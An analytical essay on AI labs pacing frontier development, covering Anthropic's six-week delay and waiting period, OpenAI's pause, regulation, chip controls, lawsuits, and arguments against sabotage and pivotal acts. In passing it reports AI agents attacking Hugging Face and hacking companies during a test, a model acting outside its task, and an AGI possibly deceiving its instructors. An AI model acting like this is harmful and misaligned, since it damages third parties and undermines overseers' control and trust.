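Anthropic's strategy has always depended partly on example. In what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and others copy it to compete for staff, customers and good publicity. Amodei asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

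One early attempt to influence the race through restraint failed. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and decided not to release it, partly because Amodei feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME estimates that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but said it was "not totally clear-cut". OpenAI could hardly have matched Anthropic's restraint, since the public had never seen the product Anthropic was holding back.

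Safety policies spread more easily than delays do. Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, though it has since changed that pledge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. But a company gives up much less by publishing a policy than by waiting, at least until it has a model that it would have to hold back under the policy.

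Amodei admits that an example is more influential when it comes from the leading company, but that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the field. Zvi objects that by staying in the lead, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei himself says the example still has some influence from second place, so Zvi doubts that leading is worth the acceleration. The objection is a good one, although nobody has measured how much influence a company loses by dropping back.

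#### OpenAI's September pause

Late in September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It was responding to attacks by its own agents on Hugging Face and several other sites. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company did not know whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that on 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

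The pause was temporary. According to Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*, OpenAI announced more powerful models over the following months. By mid-November, Google was comparing its newest model with one called GPT-6.2 Sol.

#### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic followed on 30 November. It had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

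The delay covers much less than the whole company's work. Smaller-scale internal research continues, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and it was now moving well over a hundred. It had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. These steps show in fairly good detail what a company would do with extra time, though much of the work protects models from theft and does little to show that they are aligned.

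Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic can use the model for safety work as soon as it approves the model for internal use. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

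A two-week wait slows research only slightly. Suppose that each new model makes capabilities research 20 per cent faster than the previous one did. During the wait, researchers work at five-sixths of the speed they would reach with the new model, so a 14-day wait delays the next model by a little over two days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model, which on the same assumption would delay its successor by 10 to 15 days. If new models start to double the speed of research, a 14-day wait would delay the next model by a week, so the rule's effect grows with the danger it addresses.

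The commercial cost is unclear. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day he announced the postponement, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. One day's price cannot show that investors liked the delay, since they may have been reacting to something else, but it suggests that they did not regard six weeks as a disaster.

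Amodei thinks a complete pause would be infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi replies that Amodei does not explain how he would find out he was wrong, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. A plain answer would also help competitors by telling them how far Anthropic might go if they cooperated.

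### Google's releases and the order of events

A rival can respond to a pause by using the time to get ahead. Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn, but the dates mostly rule out explaining them as this kind of response to OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei proposes his plan, and Hassabis endorses its direction |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI halves the price of two models |
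| 23 September | The head of Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 is in post-training |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models |
| 1 October | Google introduces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 28 October | Google gives selected cyber defenders access to Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 10 November | Google begins releasing Carbon more widely |
| Mid-November | Google releases Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| 18 November | Google begins releasing Gemini 4 Neon |
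| 30 November | Anthropic announces its delay, and OpenAI proposes shared limits |

All four models came out before Anthropic announced its delay, so none of them can be a reaction to the announcement. OpenAI's pause also wasn't the reason Google built Gemini 4. On 23 September Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, said that the model had entered the early stages of *post-training*, in which engineers refine a model after pretraining, the long first stage of training. He expected to launch it "much earlier" than the end of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Steadies After Worst Drop In A Month*. Google must therefore have completed pretraining before anyone outside OpenAI could have known about the pause.

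Google also had ordinary reasons to hurry. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* said the company had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Its stronger "Pro" model was months late because it had missed internal targets for coding, according to Clubic's *Gemini 4* (2026). Alphabet's shares had just fallen nearly 5 per cent in two days as investors worried about competition from Meta.

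Google did not slow down after its competitors began to talk about pacing. Eleven days after Hassabis endorsed Amodei's direction, Kavukcuoglu said Google intended to release an early version of Gemini 4 "as soon as possible". On 28 October Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote that Carbon "shows the pace at which we're pushing the frontier", in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

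Google did take some precautions with Carbon, limiting it to selected cyber defenders for nearly two weeks while it continued to test safeguards, before releasing it more widely. Withholding a model from the public makes misuse less likely, but it does not necessarily slow development of the next one. Amodei's plan did not forbid new releases, and Google had made no specific promise, so it cannot be said to have broken an agreement.

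OpenAI's restraint may nevertheless have put it at a disadvantage. Pichai announced that Carbon ranked first on an independent index of model performance, and Google compared it with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched in early September. If GPT-6.1 Astra had gone on sale, Carbon would have faced a newer competitor and might not have ranked first. If so, Google gained from OpenAI's decision without changing its own plans. A company deciding whether to pause has to expect even a rival that means no harm to gain in this way.

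### What the other companies matched

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's announcement within hours but did not offer a delay of its own. Besides the flexible limits on superintelligence, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers prove they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Unlike Amodei, they did not call for a law.

OpenAI had probably been working on the idea already. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* notes that Pachocki had called for shared measures of AI progress in an essay on 22 November, eight days earlier. OpenAI may have timed its statement to follow Amodei's essay, but the content was not simply a reply to his.

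OpenAI also published its progress on perplexity over time, although competitors could learn from the figures. A lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight. For the measure to work across companies, they would have to test all their models, including unreleased ones, on the same text and divide it into units in the same way.

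The companies have so far copied one another's procedures much more readily than one another's delays. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, and Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several leading companies signed, encourages similar steps across the industry. OpenAI's September pause produced no comparable response. Anthropic postponed a training run two months later, but Amodei presented the decision as a way to hold his company to a higher standard, so the postponement is weak evidence that OpenAI's example persuaded him.

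At the start of December 2026, it was still unclear whether anyone would match Anthropic's six-week pause. A rival could do so by postponing a large training run of its own before Anthropic resumes in January. Another set of principles would be welcome but would not give anyone more time.

### When a request or a pause can work

A rival can match restraint only if it can see it. Outsiders cannot observe pretraining, so competitors have to take Anthropic's word for the delay unless its evaluators confirm it. The industry's record of self-reporting does not inspire much trust. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a test in May, but only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Google also says that Neon acted outside its assigned task in only 0.09 per cent of cases, but Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and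 science tasks* (2026) points out that nobody has independently verified this figure.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators would report bad news. Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff, and they published the finding that Anthropic's development had become about twice as fast in a year, which was awkward for a company calling for a slower pace. Evaluators willing to publish this would probably also report a secret training run if they had enough access to discover it.

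Rivals also need to know what starts a pause and what would end it. The 2023 letter named a limit and a minimum period. OpenAI's September pause followed misconduct by its own agents, which a competitor could dismiss as OpenAI's problem. Anthropic's delay has a provisional end date but continues if Amodei is dissatisfied, and another company cannot apply that standard to its own models. OpenAI's proposed thresholds would be more useful. At the first, a developer would have to show that people could still monitor its models before it went further. OpenAI concedes that applying such standards will require some judgement, so companies would still need an outsider to settle disputes.

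If no other company follows, a pause gains time only if the company pausing has a lead. In November 2026, it was not obvious that Anthropic had one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and Neon 61 on the index that Pichai cited, according to Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*, although Anthropic's unreleased models may have been stronger. Without a lead, the delay may make Anthropic's next model safer, but it gains no time unless others follow.

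American companies as a group do have a lead over Chinese projects, though seldom more than the six to 12 months that Amodei estimates. He warns that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. If every American frontier company matched Anthropic's six weeks, they would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. They could do that once or twice and stay ahead, but they would lose the lead if they took the extra year or two that Amodei would like, unless China slowed down as well.

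Finally, the people who make the rival's decisions must share the group's fear. Altman wrote on 30 November that limiting superintelligence was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and his company had by then halted a model that it could have sold. Hassabis seemed to share the fear too, but he had handed over the leadership of Google DeepMind in August, and his successor was trying to catch up. A group that hopes to persuade a rival should find out who sets the rival's training schedule before relying on an endorsement.

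Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports to it.

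## Slowing a rival against its will

Requests and pauses help only if the rival is willing to slow down. If it refuses, a safety-focused group can ask a government to restrict the rival, sue it, or try to sabotage it. There is some evidence about the lawful methods, because Anthropic lobbies for new laws and chip controls and Elon Musk has sued OpenAI. The debate about sabotage is almost entirely hypothetical.

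### Amodei's five principles

The essay in which Amodei announced Anthropic's delay also proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI both list them:

- *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess a new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also report serious incidents.
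- *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- *Embedded evaluators.* The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted voluntarily would become compulsory at every frontier company.
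- *A waiting period.* The wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors would become compulsory, and a regulator could extend it beyond the initial 60 to 90 days.
- *Pacing.* Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a way to identify them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules would almost certainly not have covered a start-up like Vicarious.

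Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. He would let people sue a company that caused harm through lack of reasonable care, even if it had followed every federal rule.

A law like this slows the company that asked for it as well as its rivals. If it slowed every frontier company equally, it would delay dangerous AI without shortening anyone's lead.

### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

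When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. David Sacks had already accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). In August 2026 he compared the proposed regulator to the DMV, the American licensing offices known for their queues, and expected models to wait in line for approval while China won.

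Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not staff a compliance department. He also thought that restricting open models would force businesses to buy access from companies such as Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar complaint about the November principles. According to Freedom Bunker, he believed that rules for companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out.

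A fixed compliance cost burdens smaller companies more than larger ones. If compliance costs every company $50 million a year, that is 10 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.1 per cent for one earning $50 billion. The burden is heaviest on a company that has just become large enough for the law to apply, which may be the incumbents' most promising challenger.

The argument is much weaker for small companies. The framework Miller was criticising would not have covered his ten-person start-up, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for small companies that are not at the frontier. But a small company may depend on a large developer's open model, and if regulators blocked that model's release, the small company would lose it without having broken any rule. Such a block would have a real safety reason, since nobody can recall a model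 once people have downloaded it, and the block would also bring Anthropic customers.

Other critics think Anthropic asks for too little. A draft bill from the company leaked in October, and Diario TI says it would have overridden state laws. Amodei opposed doing so in his essay a month later. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the June proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company ultimately wants. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) still took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would accept a compromise that he would not. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said the company lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever it recommends in its essays.

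Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

Anthropic could be guilty of both faults, because a law can be easy on incumbents and still keep challengers out. The best evidence is how a law would affect the company that proposed it. Under the pacing principle, regulators would first stop whichever company reached a threshold first, so a leading company that supports such a rule is risking its own lead. If the government instead set the threshold at a level the leaders had already passed, their safeguards would be in place and only the followers would have to stop and build them.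 Amodei has not proposed any threshold values, so nobody can yet tell which kind of law his would be.

Le Pogam also complained that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a fair objection to any law that lets a regulator stop a training run, because an official could use the same power against a company for political reasons. Amodei wants the law to set clear procedures for blocking a model, which would help, especially if a company could quickly appeal to a court.

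### When the careful company slows down most

Rohin Shah, who had warned Grace about the overhang, also worried that restrictions might constrain careful companies most. A careful company follows the purpose of a rule, even where a careless one would do only the minimum needed to comply. If Shah is right, a law meant to slow dangerous projects could put one of them in the lead.

Suppose a careful company is due to reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and a careless one in month 14. As in an earlier example, a careless project that arrives in month 12 carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, each month of delay lowers the risk by one point, and a careful developer lowers it by eight. Without a law, the careful company arrives first, with a risk of 12 per cent. If a law delays the careful company by four months and the careless one by only one, the careless company arrives first, in month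 15, with a risk of 17 per cent. The law has then delayed the capability by three months but raised the risk by five points. If it had delayed both companies by four months, the risk would have fallen to 8 per cent.

Risk reports are especially easy to game. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't easily satisfy on paper. He adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps another that it treats as its real policy. If even a company that asks for regulation does this, a group should not expect much from a law that only requires documents.

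The other principles are harder to evade. A regulator who can test a model and stop its training depends less on the developer's honesty, and an embedded evaluator may notice when a report leaves something out. Shah's objection is therefore a reason to prefer tests and inspections to self-reporting. It is also a reason to worry about foreign developers, because an American law cannot stop them from training a model in their own countries.

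### Chip export controls

Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Amodei wants it to go further by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off China's remote access to data centres elsewhere. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants this because a larger lead over China would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully.

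Chip controls slow the follower, so they do not directly delay the first dangerous system. They help only if the leader uses its longer lead to be careful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, estimates that tighter controls and measures against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lead has averaged seven months since 2023, so this would add five to 17 months. American companies could spend some of this time on safety without falling behind China, but they would still be only a few months apart. Amodei therefore wants chip controls alongside a domestic law, and he is right that neither would lead to much caution without the other.

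Anthropic also claims that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This is good evidence of weaker protection against misuse, but weak evidence about which country's companies are more likely to lose control of a model. The attack on Hugging Face came from an American company's agents.

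#### Whether the controls slow anyone

Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful". It cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies also name the chip shortage as one of their main constraints. They know the shortage first-hand and do not obviously benefit from admitting weakness, although they might hope to persuade Washington to allow more chip sales.

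But the same paper says that Chinese models remain close behind American ones. Anthropic blames smuggling, other loopholes, and distillation. It may be right, but the gap could also be small because chips matter less than Anthropic thinks. Nobody can observe how quickly Chinese companies would have advanced with unrestricted access to chips, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge because it competes with them. The evidence supports the claim that chip shortages slow Chinese developers, but it does not show by how many months.

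In January 2025, DeepSeek's cheap and capable model convinced many people that the controls had failed. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei replied that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $25 million a year later, so a follower could match last year's quality without much money or many chips. Meanwhile, the newest models were getting more expensive. This explains how a country can come close to the frontier while the controls still make it harder to take the lead. It also means the controls cannot keep a dangerous capability out of reach for long after somebody has built it.

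Miller objects that the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry and so created a fierce competitor. Anthropic replies that China started its main chip programmes years before 2022 and still cannot make enough advanced chips. Both may be partly right, since a country that already wants its own industry can try harder when its supplier cuts it off. Going by the forecasts for Huawei, China's chip industry is unlikely to become a fierce competitor soon. If dangerous AI is decades away, however, the controls may have gained a few years but ended any later influence over China's chip supply.

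#### How the controls look from Beijing

The controls might also intensify the rivalry that makes everyone rush. Slowing China while American companies continue at full speed counts as racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense. Chinese officials would have little reason to see the policy as a safety measure, especially when Anthropic's paper describes the goal as a lead for democracies.

A longer lead may frighten the follower more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country has an incentive to start a war before its rival builds AGI if it believes AGI would let the rival dominate it. The incentive is stronger if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. A 24-month lead gives the leader more time to be careful than a seven-month lead, but it also gives the follower more reason to doubt such a promise.

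Anthropic believes instead that talks with China on safety will go best when the United States is well ahead. Its paper also points out that governments hesitate to regulate when they fear falling behind, and InfoCom notes that Trump has used the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. A longer lead would weaken that argument but might not end it, because Qian found that people in Washington could not say how large a lead would satisfy them.

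On balance, chip controls are easier to defend when they come with limits at home and an offer to relax the controls in return for verified restraint. The offer gives the other side something to gain by slowing down. Without limits at home, the controls mainly help one side win.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of breaking a promise to keep it a nonprofit. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. He also sought damages, which CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts at $150 billion. If he had won, OpenAI might have found it much harder to raise the large sums needed to train frontier models.

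On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk promised to appeal, complaining that the court had ruled on a technicality. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult. The verdict also left open whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law when they raised money for the company, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

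OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and the company had a good argument. Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that OpenAI's lawyers presented him as a direct commercial rival with every incentive to harm OpenAI. They also argued that he had supported a for-profit version of OpenAI and had registered a company for it.

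There is some evidence on the other side, since Musk asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm rather than to him. But xAI would still have gained from a weakened OpenAI, and it sued OpenAI separately for allegedly stealing trade secrets. A judge dismissed that case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded an xAI engineer to take the secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

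Musk may have been sincerely worried about OpenAI's mission and also pleased to hurt a competitor. A court does not need to decide which motive was stronger, but other companies and the public will still form an opinion. A group that sues over safety can make its motive more believable by asking for a remedy that gives it no advantage, such as independent inspections that it would also accept. It can also sue every comparable company. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, mentions a suit to stop AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which would be hard to explain as a favour to one of them.

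Musk's suit does not seem to have slowed OpenAI much. The company raised $122 billion in March 2026, a few weeks before the trial. Litigation is slow, and a frontier company can keep training models in the meantime. A court order could still stop a project abruptly, but a group that wants a delay within months should not rely on one.

### What sabotage would do

A group that has failed with every lawful means might consider sabotage. The most detailed objections in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* came from a commenter who otherwise favoured almost any measure against unsafe AI. The commenter expected developers who feared sabotage to work in private. Outsiders would then think the danger had passed and neglect even lawful measures until it was too late.

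A frontier company could not easily hide today, because it needs enormous data centres and paying customers, but it could still hide what matters most. If it feared saboteurs, it would be much less willing to admit outside evaluators such as METR's researchers. Sabotage would therefore reduce the openness that competitors need to trust each other's promises and regulators need to enforce a law.

The commenter also expected the public to see the company as the victim and the saboteurs as villains. People would then see everyone who warned about AI as a villain, including those who had never broken a law, and stop listening to the warnings. Reactions in the thread slightly support this prediction. Although nobody had done anything, one reader wrote that comments about sabotage made it seem more likely that the site was home to a dangerous doomsday cult, and a newer member threatened to leave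 if the attitude spread.

A group without an army or a legislature depends almost entirely on other people believing what it says about the danger. If it loses their trust, it also loses its best chance of getting a law, a treaty or a matched pause. Another participant mocked this concern for appearances, since looking bad is plainly better than letting an AI destroy everything. That would be a good answer if only the group's pride were at stake.

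There are also too many projects to sabotage. A saboteur would have to stop all of them, in every country, for as long as anyone might build dangerous AI. This objection is stronger now than it was in 2012 because today's companies are close behind one another, so even stopping the leader completely would gain little time. The runner-up would then keep racing, with better security and less trust in anyone who asked it to slow down.

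The commenter's claim that reckless developers would ignore the threat of sabotage is less convincing. Someone replied that the sabotage would not be meant to deter anyone, and that saboteurs would act secretly and only against a dangerous project that was nearly finished. This answers the point about threats but not the commenter's other objections. Being discovered even once could discredit the whole movement, and if nobody knew why the project had failed, its developers could try again.

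Sabotage is wrong whether or not it works. It can injure people who have done nothing illegal and believe they are building something useful. It also lets a few people whom nobody chose and nobody can remove make a decision that affects everyone. Safety-focused groups usually make the same objection to AI companies, that a handful of people are risking everyone's lives without asking them.

### Certain and imminent catastrophe

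The best argument for sabotage assumes a situation in which these objections no longer matter. In 2012, one opponent of sabotage accepted that if people were certain an unfriendly AI would go online within days, everyone would have a responsibility to stop it by any means possible. Concern for property or reputation would be absurd if the alternative were everyone on Earth dying. The opponent still rejected sabotage, because such a situation was very unlikely and discussing it would do harm in the meantime.

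A group would find it very hard to be certain that a system nobody has yet run is dangerous. Suppose that one ambitious AI project in a thousand would cause a catastrophe, and that a group has a test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both dangerous and harmless projects. Among 100,000 projects, 100 are dangerous, and the test catches 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. A group that acted on the test would therefore attack about ten harmless projects for every dangerous one.

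A frontier company is more likely to be dangerous than a random start-up. If the chance is one in four before the test, a positive result from a test that is right 99 times in 100 raises it to 97 per cent. But nobody has a test for catastrophe that accurate, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time raises the chance only to 57 per cent. That is more than enough to justify an emergency inspection or a temporary order to stop, but far short of the certainty the argument depends on.

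The judgment of people who feel certain is likely to be unreliable, because they have often spent years expecting the catastrophe they want to prevent, and a small group that plans in secret cannot ask outsiders to check its reasoning. The scientists who feared a German atomic bomb were brilliant and sincere, but they were wrong, and they had far more time to correct their error than such a group would have.

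A group that did have conclusive evidence could show it to the company's own staff, its competitors and the government. All of them would want to survive, and between them they could stop the system lawfully and much more reliably than saboteurs could. Private sabotage could be justified only if the evidence removed reasonable doubt but could not persuade anyone with legal authority in time. That is possible, but much rarer than a group being wrong and failing to persuade anyone for that reason.

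### Critch's argument against planning to shut everyone down

Some people have wanted an AI company to build a safe AGI first and then use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. People in the field call this a *pivotal act*, a single action that decisively changes the long-term outlook. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued against this plan in 2022.

He accepts most of the reasoning behind the plan, including that AGI could cause human extinction and that if other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he does not agree that the first developer must therefore destroy the others. A company close to AGI will probably develop other startling capabilities along the way. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can help bring in regulation, so technologists do not have to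 do everything themselves, as the plan assumes.

Critch also thinks the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. Other companies would learn of it from departing employees and fear for their property and even their safety. Cooperation would become difficult, and each competitor would have more reason to build powerful AI first. Within the company, recruits who questioned the plan would look disloyal, and staff would begin to distrust one another. If the company did obtain a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor could prepare a defence. Using it would also be dangerous, because an AGI instructed to invade other people's computers might be deceiving the people who instructed it.

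He does think humanity should be able to shut down an AI in an emergency, such as when one has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one, but he objects to AI developers holding that power. A public institution can have rules about when to act and courts to restrain it, and it does not profit when a competitor disappears. Other companies also have less to fear from a police force that might stop any dangerous project than from a competitor that intends to stop all its rivals.

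This depends on public institutions being willing to act. In 2026 the public saw AI agents attack real companies, the kind of demonstration Critch had in mind. Many people responded, including more than a thousand employees of frontier companies, but Trump kept playing down the wider dangers and warning that strict rules would slow the country. Critch was probably too hopeful about how quickly evidence would lead to regulation. Even so, a slow government gives a group reason to work harder to persuade voters and legislators, and it doesn't make an AI company a safer substitute for government.

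### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten groups fear the same rival and each could sabotage it alone, but sabotage would be a mistake. Each group weighs the evidence carefully and independently, and has only a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to act. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent.

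The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any member of a large group can act alone, the member most convinced that acting is right decides for the group, and that person has often made the largest error. This mistake is likely even when everyone is well-meaning and fairly sensible.

| Number of groups | Chance that at least one acts, if each has a 10% chance of error | If each has a 2% chance of error |
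|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |

If ten groups each have a 10 per cent chance of error and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one errs is about 65 per cent. To lower that to 10 per cent, each group would need to reduce its own chance to about 1 per cent. If the groups all read the same reports and talk to the same people, they will tend to be wrong together, and at their original error rate the chance that at least one errs will be between 10 and 65 per cent.

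The groups can avoid most of the problem by agreeing that none of them will act unless at least six of the ten approve. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 65 per cent to about one in 7,000. But the rule could also block justified sabotage. If sabotage were justified and each group had only an even chance of recognising it, six or more would approve just 38 per cent of the time. The rule makes sense when a wrongful attack would do lasting damage and the groups still have lawful ways to respond.

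AI companies face the same curse. If ten companies could each build a dangerous system and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing it safe, at least one would probably build it. Allowing ten private groups to sabotage those companies would add a second kind of fatal mistake, even though a saboteur might claim to be correcting the first. A law or an international agreement can deal with both problems, because it takes the decision away from whoever is most confident.

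### Deterrence between states

One serious proposal uses the threat of sabotage, but it is meant for governments. It appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other.

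Suppose one state tries to build a superintelligence and dominate the others. If it succeeds, its rivals lose their independence, and if it loses control of the system, everyone in those rival states may die. The rivals therefore have strong reason to disable the project before it is finished. Because the first state knows this, it has less to gain from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already more or less in this position. They want governments to make it stable by stating clearly what would provoke a response and keeping any response limited.

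A threat of sabotage can deter a state even if the sabotage might fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual view of an AI race, in which a state gets 4 units for racing alone and 3 if both sides hold back. If successful sabotage would leave the racing state with nothing, the state does better on average by holding back when the sabotage has more than a one in four chance of success. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence might be an alternative to racing, though they give much more weight to cooperation.

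The proposal has serious weaknesses. Software progress is much harder to detect than missiles are, so a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Nobody has agreed how much progress would justify an attack. The country under attack might also respond with force, which could lead to the preventive war the proposal is meant to avoid.

Even if the proposal works for states, it does not justify a private group doing the same. Deterrence requires a public threat with clear conditions, so that the other side knows how to avoid the attack. The secret sabotage that one participant suggested in 2012 would deter nobody. A state can also promise to leave the rival alone if it stops, and can use inspectors and diplomats to confirm that the rival has stopped. The United States and China have begun to create some of the necessary channels, including an AI incident hotline that Amodei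 welcomed. A private group that made such a threat would be admitting that it planned a crime, and it could not promise that nine other groups would respect the bargain.

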